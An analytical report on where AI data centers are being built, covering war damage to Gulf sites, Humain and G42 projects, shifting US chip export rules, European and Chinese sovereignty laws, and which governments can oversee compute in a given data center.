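Construction continued despite the delay. In December Khazna, the G42 company that builds the campus, finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It was starting to test the power, cooling and computers and preparing for the next phase. The target was to have this capacity online in 2026, so Khazna will miss it by at most a few months unless the testing goes badly. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data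 center in Ajman, another emirate (Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*). A site of that size takes about 22 months to build in the UAE, so work on it must have begun before the war, and it is not an early part of the dispersed network.

In November OpenAI also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in government, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). None of this requires OpenAI to put expensive equipment within range of Iranian drones. It could lose a ministry as a software customer, and if the funds invest, the money at risk will be Emirati. The November agreements are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI now thinks the campus is safe.

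### Humain's projects

Humain has announced more since the war began, not less. It told Bloomberg in September that its schedule was on track despite the fighting.

- In September it and the developer DataVolt began work on the first 100 megawatts of the planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)).
- Later that month it chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a six-gigawatt campus, although on terms that bring the contractor in while the project is still at the planning stage (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)).
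- In October it invited bids for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, a contract worth about $1 billion, with an option to double the size (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)).
- By November its target for 2030 had risen from 1.9 gigawatts to 3.

Oxagon is more than 1,000 kilometers from Iran, while Abu Dhabi is about 250. Iran's longer-range weapons can reach both, but a longer flight gives defenders more time. DataVolt had chosen Oxagon before the war, so the war did not prompt that choice.

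Only a small part of the money for all this is in place. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, including computing equipment, three gigawatts would cost about $132 billion. In November Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for about $2.6 billion in cash, or 2% of that cost, plus some of its own AI and digital assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco had agreed to the deal in October 2025 and completed it after the war began, but the Public Investment Fund keeps the other 51%, so the sale moved risk from one part of the Saudi state to another. A week after the sale closed, Humain signed $667 million of financing with Infra, the national infrastructure fund, which would pay for two thirds of one data center like the one in Riyadh, without chips (Arab News' *Humain, Infra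 sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)).

Customers have committed to even less. In October the Dutch cloud company Nebius became Oxagon's first customer, signing a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts that should start operating in late 2027 (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). Humain also added 84 megawatts to its deal with Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer it did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Together the two customers account for about 3% of the 2030 target.

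Some customers may also choose Gulf data centers for reasons unrelated to safety. Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the kingdom. A startup could therefore rent servers in Riyadh to get Humain's money.

### Resilience, earthquake or target

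Most of the optimistic forecasts date from the first months of the war. DGA Group, an advisory firm, predicted on March 10 that American-led investment in Gulf data centers would hold up in the long term and that most investors would consider the risk manageable (DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers tested* (2026)). Investors and analysts told Semafor that month that they expected companies to spread their data over more locations, which would benefit Europe, without abandoning the Gulf. Reuters' account of the new Emirati plan suggests that they were right that data would be spread out, although the UAE is doing much of this within its own borders.

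Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks saw no slowdown. "If anything, the volumes of work are only up," he said in Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*. In the same article, Morgan Stanley's Mayank Maheshwari expected the big cloud companies to divert some projects to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. They could both be right, because Whyte mostly describes work that governments had already ordered, while Maheshwari is talking about what companies with a choice will do next. Whyte's firm and DGA also earn money by advising investors in places like the Gulf, so they have some interest in presenting the danger as manageable.

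Soliman gives the fullest argument for resilience. He argues that the Gulf still has state capital, cheap energy and proximity to customers in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. A signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. Amazon's experience weakens the argument from proximity a little, since many of its Gulf customers now work from other regions and evidently tolerate the delay. Soliman also points out that Taiwan built its chip industry under five decades of Chinese threats, but China never fired on the fabs, whereas Iran has already hit data centers in the Gulf.

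Daniel Benaim, who was responsible for the Arabian Peninsula at the State Department under President Biden, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. Both he and Soliman could be right, because the Gulf's reputation could suffer badly while its governments keep building. Foreign investors would then demand better terms. War insurance for a data center has already become about twenty times as expensive, and Soliman concedes that several American companies are waiting to see how the war ends.

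A third group of analysts thinks the data centers attracted the attacks because of who owned them. Muhammad Saad argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) that the Gulf states made themselves targets by choosing American technology over Chinese, and that Washington then relied on the same cloud companies for its war. He cites reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on Iran's target list. Soliman expects more computing in the Gulf to attract every actor with a stake in who controls it.

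The pattern of damage fits this explanation. All three data centers that drones damaged in March were Amazon's. Even if Amazon had owned 20 of the Gulf's 233 data centers, the chance of three random hits all landing on Amazon's would have been only about 1 in 2,000. Iran publicly stated its reason after the July strike. Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon. A cloud company can do Pentagon work anywhere, so that work need not have run in the buildings Iran hit, but an attacker who wants to punish the company may not care.

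If Saad is right, the risk to a data center depends on who owns it as well as where it is. A local bank's server room in Dubai would be safer than a hyperscaler's data center a few kilometers away, and the Abu Dhabi campus would add to the danger around it. By June, Gulf allies had lost faith in the American security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). That is early evidence against the hope that American data centers would protect the Gulf by drawing Washington closer.

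### What continued building shows

The parties with a stake in Gulf data centers have reacted very differently to the war, and those that kept spending most freely are mostly states.

| Party | What it risks in the Gulf | What it did after the war began |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and the Emirati state | The Abu Dhabi campus | Finished the first two buildings, reportedly plans to spread out the rest |
| Saudi state fund and Aramco | The money in Humain | Completed the Aramco deal, raised the target for 2030 |
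| Amazon | Its own cloud regions | Asked customers to move elsewhere, is replacing damaged equipment |
| OpenAI | Little until it signs the lease | Had not signed by September, made other agreements in November |
| Nebius | Little until its agreement is final | Signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 megawatts |

The Gulf states' spending on data centers does not show that the danger is low, because they had other reasons to build at home and can absorb large losses. The UAE has also hedged. According to Semafor, G42, the Gulf's leading AI company, has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, which suggests that it was not relying mainly on the Gulf even before the war.

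Amazon's conduct is more informative, because it has been hit twice in Bahrain and knows the costs better than any other company. It is rebuilding in the UAE. In September it still planned to open a new $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia in December, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). Amazon had presumably spent much of that sum by then, because it announced the region in 2024, so opening it would show only that Amazon thinks the rest is worth spending. Buying a second generation of chips for the region in a few years would show more clearly that Amazon is confident in the location.

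Brookfield, a large investment firm, is the best example of an outside investor that stayed. It confirmed during the war that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's state fund would go ahead. If Brookfield pays a substantial share without a guarantee, its investment is a private forecast that Qatar will be safe enough, but if the Qatari fund covers most of the losses, the partnership is another state project with a private partner.

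Private investors may soon have to carry more of the risk of building in the Gulf, which would make construction there easier to interpret as a forecast of stability. The war has strained Gulf budgets. The Saudi fund now insists that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign", an adviser at Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock. Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for new data centers and wants to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, when most of its construction spending will still lie ahead. The price investors pay for those shares will reflect the danger of war as well as the prospects of the business, and the prospectus will have to describe the war.

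G42 is also looking for outside capital and has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to keep its access to American chips after 2027. Because most of G42's computing capacity is in the United States, the sale price might depend more on the value of data centers there than on the safety of those in the Gulf, even though an American buyer would be putting its own money into the company that leads the Abu Dhabi campus.

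## Export controls, sovereignty laws and deals that steer location

G42 has talked to American buyers partly because a company's nationality now affects which chips it can import and where it can put them. The United States controls the export of nearly all the best AI chips, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because their design and production depend on American technology. A rule change in Washington could therefore stop the next shipment of chips to a data center in Abu Dhabi or Johor, even if the region is at peace.

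An export ban normally stops new deliveries but does not affect chips already installed. If a ban takes effect three years after a one-gigawatt site opens, the owner can run the old chips for about two more years. The owner then has an idle site with 20 years of useful life left and a book value of about $11 billion, a quarter of the original $44 billion. A ban therefore costs the owner much less than losing the site in a war, unless it also restricts who may use the chips already there, as the newest American rule does.

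### American chip rules since 2022

The Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced chips on October 7, 2022, with a rule aimed at China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the license requirement to more chips and more destinations, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In 2024 BIS, which issues export licenses, began letting foreign data centers that passed its checks import chips under one general authorization, provided that the host country assured Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

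The most ambitious rule came five days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a license for advanced chips everywhere in the world and then made exceptions. It was meant to supply destinations willing to accept security conditions, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. In practice it sorted countries into three tiers:

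- The United States and 18 close allies, among them Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy almost freely.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically nothing.
- All other countries, from Switzerland and Poland to India, Malaysia and the UAE, had a quota.

The quota was set in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply to exceed the quota, under conditions that would have determined much of where they built data centers. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single country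 outside them, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. On May 15, the United States and the UAE announced the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, which would have room for more than two million chips. American tenants might have filled part of it under the 7% limit, but the quota made a campus of that size led by an Emirati company hard to imagine. The campus could become possible that week without any investor changing their view of Gulf security.

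| Date | American measure | Effect on where chips could go |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | License needed for China |
| October 2023 | Revision | More chips and countries covered, including the Gulf |
| October 2024 | Approved data centers | Easier exports to sites that passed checks |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Licenses worldwide, three tiers |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal | Diffusion rule not enforced |
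| September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Blacklist extended to companies that listed firms own by half or more |
| November 2025 | Suspension | Affiliates rule on hold for a year |
| January 2026 | New policy for China | Some older chips allowed case by case |
| May 2026 | Guidance | Chinese-owned companies need a license in any country |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, licenses for five more countries |

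That makes ten changes in 49 months, or about one every five months. A large data center takes 22 to 42 months to build, so a developer could expect four to eight changes between approval and opening. Some of the ten loosened the rules, and few affected every country. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, suspended the affiliates rule six weeks after the rule appeared. An investor who correctly predicted the direction of American policy could still be wrong about the rule in force when the chips were due to ship.

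### The rules in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and formally repealed the diffusion rule. Exporters still need a license to send advanced chips to China, the Gulf and many other places. They now also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an above-normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

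In those five countries, buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the license requirement if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian or Japanese company in Johor now needs a license for chips that Microsoft can install there without one. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, treats the exemption as a gain for American cloud companies. If the American share of Johor's capacity rises in 2027, the exemption could explain the increase even if confidence in Malaysia has not grown.

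BIS confirmed in May that companies with a Chinese parent need a license for chips in any country, although officials disagreed about whether earlier rules had left a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The November rule also covers renting. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that gives such companies more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, or three to five cabinets of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, well under a thousandth of a one-gigawatt campus.

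Operators can't easily avoid the limit by splitting work among data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total across data centers that share resources over a network, and that an owner needs a license if it starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already rent out more than the limit must get a license by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

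BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next, from its license requirement. ByteDance plans a $41 billion project in Brazil, which is now subject to that requirement, and the company would need a license anyway because it is Chinese. Under the exemption, it could run TikTok's recommendations on rented American chips there, but it would need a license to train a leading language model on them.

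Congress may soon put parts of this into law through three bills attached to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

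- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

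Beijing had already denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tracking could help risky locations, because Washington would have less reason to ban chips in Johor if it could verify that they had stayed there. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, doubts that the bill would provide that verification. In the version that a House committee passed in March, Commerce would choose among several mechanisms and have up to a year to require one. On-site inspections are only one option, and the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection to predictable inspections is familiar from nuclear monitoring.

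### Chips for alignment in the Gulf

The Gulf states get chips by bargaining for licenses. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds data centers in the United States. The White House said in May 2025 that the American data centers the UAE financed would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

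Because of this matching rule, G42's large American capacity may not be only a hedge against danger in the Gulf. If the whole obligation fell on G42, a quarter of that capacity would be enough to match what it has in the UAE now. The rest could be a hedge, or it could be meant to match the gigawatts still to come in Abu Dhabi.

Far fewer chips have been licensed than were discussed. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The first license for G42, in November 2025, covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. At 100 to 140 kilowatts for a cabinet of 72, these would use 50 to 70 megawatts, a quarter to a third of the first 200 megawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus. Microsoft has separate licenses for the UAE, covering the equivalent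 of 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

Humain, the Saudi company, got a license for 35,000 Blackwell chips on the same day as G42. It had announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States, so the license covered less than 6% of that maximum. Saad writes in Responsible Statecraft that both companies had to phase out Huawei hardware and sell their stakes in Chinese technology platforms. Saudi Arabia also raised its general pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion that month, but it has not published a matching rule like the Emirati one.

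Washington licenses the chips in batches, so it can stop after any of them. This protects it against diversion and also helps the Gulf governments judge how large a building they can safely finish. To fill five gigawatts of data centers, a government would need dozens of approvals in a row, under at least two American presidents. If it needed 30 batches and each had a 98% chance of approval, the chance of getting all of them would be about 55%. This overstates the danger, because a refusal would probably mean a delay or fewer chips, but it suggests why G42 might want American shareholders who would lose money from a refusal.

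The Gulf's break with China is better evidence of expected rule fragmentation than the campuses are. G42 began replacing Chinese equipment in 2023, well before the campus deal, and its investment arm sold its stake in ByteDance soon after. If G42 had expected the chip rules to relax in a few years, it would have had good reason to keep both Chinese and American suppliers. It evidently thought it would have to choose between them, and that the choice would matter long enough to justify the cost of switching.

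### Southeast Asia between suppliers and tenants

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export, transship or move through the country any high-performance AI chips of American origin, and to notify the government at least 30 days ahead. In a trade agreement signed that October, it also promised to align with American export controls. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, but it expects companies based there to respect them and prosecutes people who lie to get around them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia.

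Neither set of controls covered Chinese companies that rented chips without moving them. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained models there on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight H100-class chips, the engineers used about 38 million TPP, three times the new American limit.

Washington has pressured host governments as well as companies. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, more license requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. House Democrats want records on how American officials handled a diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

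A license requirement for non-American buyers in Malaysia was planned in January 2025, dropped by May, and back in November 2026. Rodrik's investor, who would accept at most a 13.3% yearly chance of reversal for a reform that added 10 percentage points to the return, would not have built there to get the chips. Companies built anyway, which suggests that the value of opening early was high or that they expected any new rule to spare existing sites, as the November rule only partly did.

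An operator with many Chinese tenants now has to account for the cost of losing them. In the Carnegie model, a full 100-megawatt AI data center earns nearly $200 million a month. If the tenants had to leave in February and the operator needed six months to replace them, it would lose almost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of what the site cost. An American owner could not replace the tenants any faster, but it could buy the next generation of chips without a license, so the same building is worth more to an American company than to a Malaysian one. If sites in Johor change owners in 2027, this difference in value would be the first explanation to check.

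### Europe's search for a cloud it controls

European law rarely requires companies to keep data in Europe. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, lets personal data leave if the destination protects it adequately, and most of the uncertainty has been about whether the United States does. The EU's highest court struck down the first transatlantic data-transfer arrangement in 2015, after 15 years, and the second in 2020, after four. A third began in 2023. By the end of 2025, the three had been in force for about 22 years in total and the court had struck down two, or about 9% a year. At that rate, the chance that the court strikes one down during the five-year life of a set of chips is a little over a third.

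Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order American cloud providers to hand over data stored abroad, for example in Frankfurt. A Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee French data would never reach American authorities without French consent. To limit this risk, France's strictest cloud certification, SecNumCloud, caps non-European shareholders at 24% each and 39% together. Google and Microsoft responded by supplying technology to the French-controlled companies S3NS and Bleu, which sell the service.

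European governments want sovereign compute, AI computing capacity under a state's own control, but they differ on how much control is enough. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and formal compliance, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run and change the system. A French-controlled cloud with Nvidia chips and Microsoft software has a large degree of legal sovereignty, but it has operational sovereignty only while updates keep arriving. Cruzes also argues that training is hard to move once it is tied to one site, while delay-tolerant batch work can go almost anywhere. A country that fears being cut off would benefit most from local capacity for its hospitals and banks, whose work has to run near users every day.

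The builders have responded by adding capacity that duplicates what they already own. Amazon announced in 2024 that it would spend €7.8 billion through 2040, or about €0.5 billion a year, on a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, run by staff in the EU, although it already had a large region in Frankfurt. The Commission's AI gigafactories are in principle a larger investment in sovereignty, but they have started slowly, so they are weak evidence of what anyone will pay for it.

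### China's limits on foreign chips

China has long required duplicate capacity. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and other important data in the country. Foreign cloud companies can operate there only through Chinese partners, so Amazon's and Microsoft's Chinese regions are separate from their global networks. These sites exist to comply with the law, since the companies have no other way to serve Chinese customers.

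In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy American export rules. That November, Reuters reported that China required state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel their purchases. Removing working chips is expensive, so the order suggests that Beijing expects the foreign supply to stay unreliable. But the order also helps Chinese chipmakers find customers, and Beijing could have issued it for that reason alone, even if it expected the American rules to ease.

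The United States then loosened its own policy, but trade did not recover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case sales of chips including Nvidia's H200, one generation behind Blackwell, so long as shipments to China and Macau stayed below half of those to American customers and the buyers screened remote users. Faisal reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had just sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in a quarter. Trade can resume only if both governments permit it. If each had a 20% chance of permitting it in a given year and decided independently, both would permit it in only 4% of years.

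### Clauses that put a price on a rule change

Data center leases are mostly private, but the published terms of cloud services show who carries the risk of a new rule. Amazon's standard agreement lets it end the service immediately to comply with the law or a government's request. The customer then loses its computing and, without a backup, access to its data. A customer who accepts these terms for an important system either thinks a cutoff order is very unlikely or doesn't know about the clause.

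In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, to write that promise into its contracts with European governments, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. Microsoft would have had little reason to design such a clause unless customers had asked what would happen if their services were suspended. But the promise requires little of Microsoft unless an order comes, so it is evidence that customers are worried, not of how likely Microsoft thinks an order is.

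The EU has also made it easier to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025, its Data Act has let customers start switching on two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for the switch. Customers on short contracts now get by default an exit right they used to have to negotiate. Providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a long contract is still some evidence of confidence.

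Suppliers pass some of the risk down the chain. Nvidia said on November 30 that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia was complying with a law that had not passed, presumably because it expected Congress to pass it. An exit clause in a private lease would be even better evidence because it would have a price. Suppose an operator sees a 20% chance each year that a rule will force out a Chinese tenant, and expects to need six months to find another. It would lose 10% of a year's rent on average, so it should charge that tenant about 10% more than a Japanese tenant for the same chips. Anyone who learned both rents could work backward to the 20%.

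### A bet on lasting division, or obedience

Companies may build duplicate capacity in Europe because they expect the rules to keep diverging, or only to satisfy current rules and customers. A rough calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose a company could serve European customers from Texas and earn 5% more than it would from Germany. If a new law forbade this, the company would lose those customers and, with demand exceeding supply, might need six months to rent the Texan servers to others. Serving Europe from Texas would still earn more on average unless the yearly chance of such a law exceeded about 10%.

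The court has struck down transatlantic data arrangements at a rate of 9% a year, which is close to that threshold. But each time, most companies switched to standard contract terms and kept sending data across the Atlantic, so the chance of a real cutoff has been well below 9%. Fear of future law alone would rarely justify the German site. A customer that pays extra for local computing today is enough to justify it, and such customers exist.

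The conclusion is different for customers who can't switch quickly. A ministry that lost its cloud would wait three and a half years for a new German data center, and it couldn't recover its losses by renting out the public services that stopped working. It should therefore build or reserve local capacity even when the chance of a cutoff is far too low for a hyperscaler to do the same. States pay for duplicate capacity that private investors won't fund, so their spending reflects how much a cutoff would hurt them as well as how likely they think it is.

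The largest planned campus outside the United States became public within two days of the diffusion rule's withdrawal. This is consistent with builders following the current rule and expecting to adapt to the next one. If they were acting on long-term beliefs about blocs, the end of one rule should have moved few projects. But this is only one case, and Emirati and American officials must have been negotiating for months, perhaps knowing that the rule would be withdrawn.

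Companies that build duplicate infrastructure only because they are required to should also stop when the requirement ends. Chips in a sovereign cloud are a small commitment, because they wear out in about five years and can serve other customers in the meantime. A separate company with its own staff, certification and shareholders, like S3NS or Bleu, is harder to fold back into a global network, so its founders probably expect customers to want the separation for longer than one generation of chips.

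## Which governments can oversee AI in a given data center

In France, Google and Microsoft work through French-controlled companies because American law still applies to American firms there. Many data centers outside the United States are similarly subject to more than one government. This matters for overseeing advanced AI because, to learn what a company is training or make it stop, a government needs some power over the computers, the people who run them or the company's sales.

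Jurisdiction is a state's legal claim to regulate conduct, based on territory, nationality or another recognized link. According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a government's ability to obtain data or restrict a use also depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### Territory, nationality, chips and markets

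The host government has the police, the courts and usually the power grid. It can send inspectors, question staff, seize machines or cut the electricity within minutes. Its authority also covers foreign companies. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, used to keep a copy of its traffic in the United States, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained records there by subpoena. SWIFT later opened a center in Switzerland so that messages within Europe could stay in Europe. But the police learn little from seized servers if the data are encrypted and the keys are in another country.

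A state can also give orders to its own citizens and companies abroad. In December 2013 an American court issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal in 2016, and the dispute ended only in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act. China has similar laws for its own companies. Orders to stop serving a customer can take effect faster. According to the Associated Press, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court.

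Refusing chip exports works slowly because it affects only future deliveries, but control over servicing works faster. About a week after the first American chip controls in October 2022, American toolmakers began pulling their engineers out of the Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses chips that the supplier's government could disable remotely or lock to one location, which would make control almost instant. It predicts that importing countries will resist because a few chip-producing states would control these functions. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any.

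Finally, a government can set conditions for companies that sell to its people. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's accounts within days and restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued in Delhi. Neither company is based in the EU, but Microsoft presumably did not want to endanger its European business.

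| Link to the data center | What a government can compel | How quickly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Inspection, seizure, a power cut | Minutes to days | Encrypted data, staff and keys abroad |
| Nationality of owner or operator | Records, the end of a service | Days, or years if the company goes to court | The host may forbid the company to comply |
| Chip supply and servicing | Conditions on deliveries, repairs and updates | Weeks to years | Installed chips keep running |
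| Market access | Documents, tests of a model, its withdrawal from sale | Weeks to months | No effect on a company that sells nothing there |

### What the operator of a data center can see

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is a convenient point for overseeing AI. Large clusters are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Officials can count chips and keep them from a particular user, which is much harder with data or algorithms because anyone can copy them. Only a few companies make the best chips, so officials have few suppliers to watch.

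*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A provider would protect the models on its machines, keep records, verify customers' identities, and estimate how much computing each customer used and for what kind of work. It could also cut off customers that broke the rules.

Providers already collect much of this information for billing. Suppose a government wants to know whether a customer could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. An Nvidia H100 does at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so the run would take at least 28 million chip-hours. A provider that billed the customer for fewer hours can rule out such a run on its own machines without looking at the customer's data. At a more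 realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

One provider's bills do not show whether the customer did part of the work elsewhere, so governments would have to combine records from several providers, some of them foreign. The scheme also depends on the provider being independent of the developer, as when Anthropic uses Amazon's servers or OpenAI uses Oracle's. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so it would be reporting on itself.

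Developers could keep the records instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job, including its chip-hours, user, model and type of work, and publish how it divides its compute. In the paper's example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its compute used to develop more capable models from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not stop a company determined to cheat, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

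Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a less formal plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators could do most of their work at Anthropic's headquarters, wherever the servers are. But someone has to compare the logs with the machines in the data centers to confirm that the logs are complete.

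### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues estimated how often a foreign government could reach a data center through its operator. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, and searched by other means where it found nothing clear. After reviewing all the data by hand, they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

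| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies are known to run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment. Their share of the investment would be 48% if they ran none of the projects with unidentified operators and 84% if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%.

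Richardson and colleagues estimated that 76% of the world's compute is within American reach. They started with a figure of 54% for the share located in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%. Epoch AI's newer count puts 72% of recent AI compute in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies run half of the remaining 18%, the total is about 81%. A data center moved abroad therefore often stays within American reach, but the host government can reach it too.

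By investment, the only identified operators were American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight, including several in Africa, such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Only five countries had both. Most host governments therefore deal with at most one foreign power over their data centers. Some projects, including large ones in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. American chip controls extend beyond projects with American operators, because every AI project that disclosed its processors used American designs.

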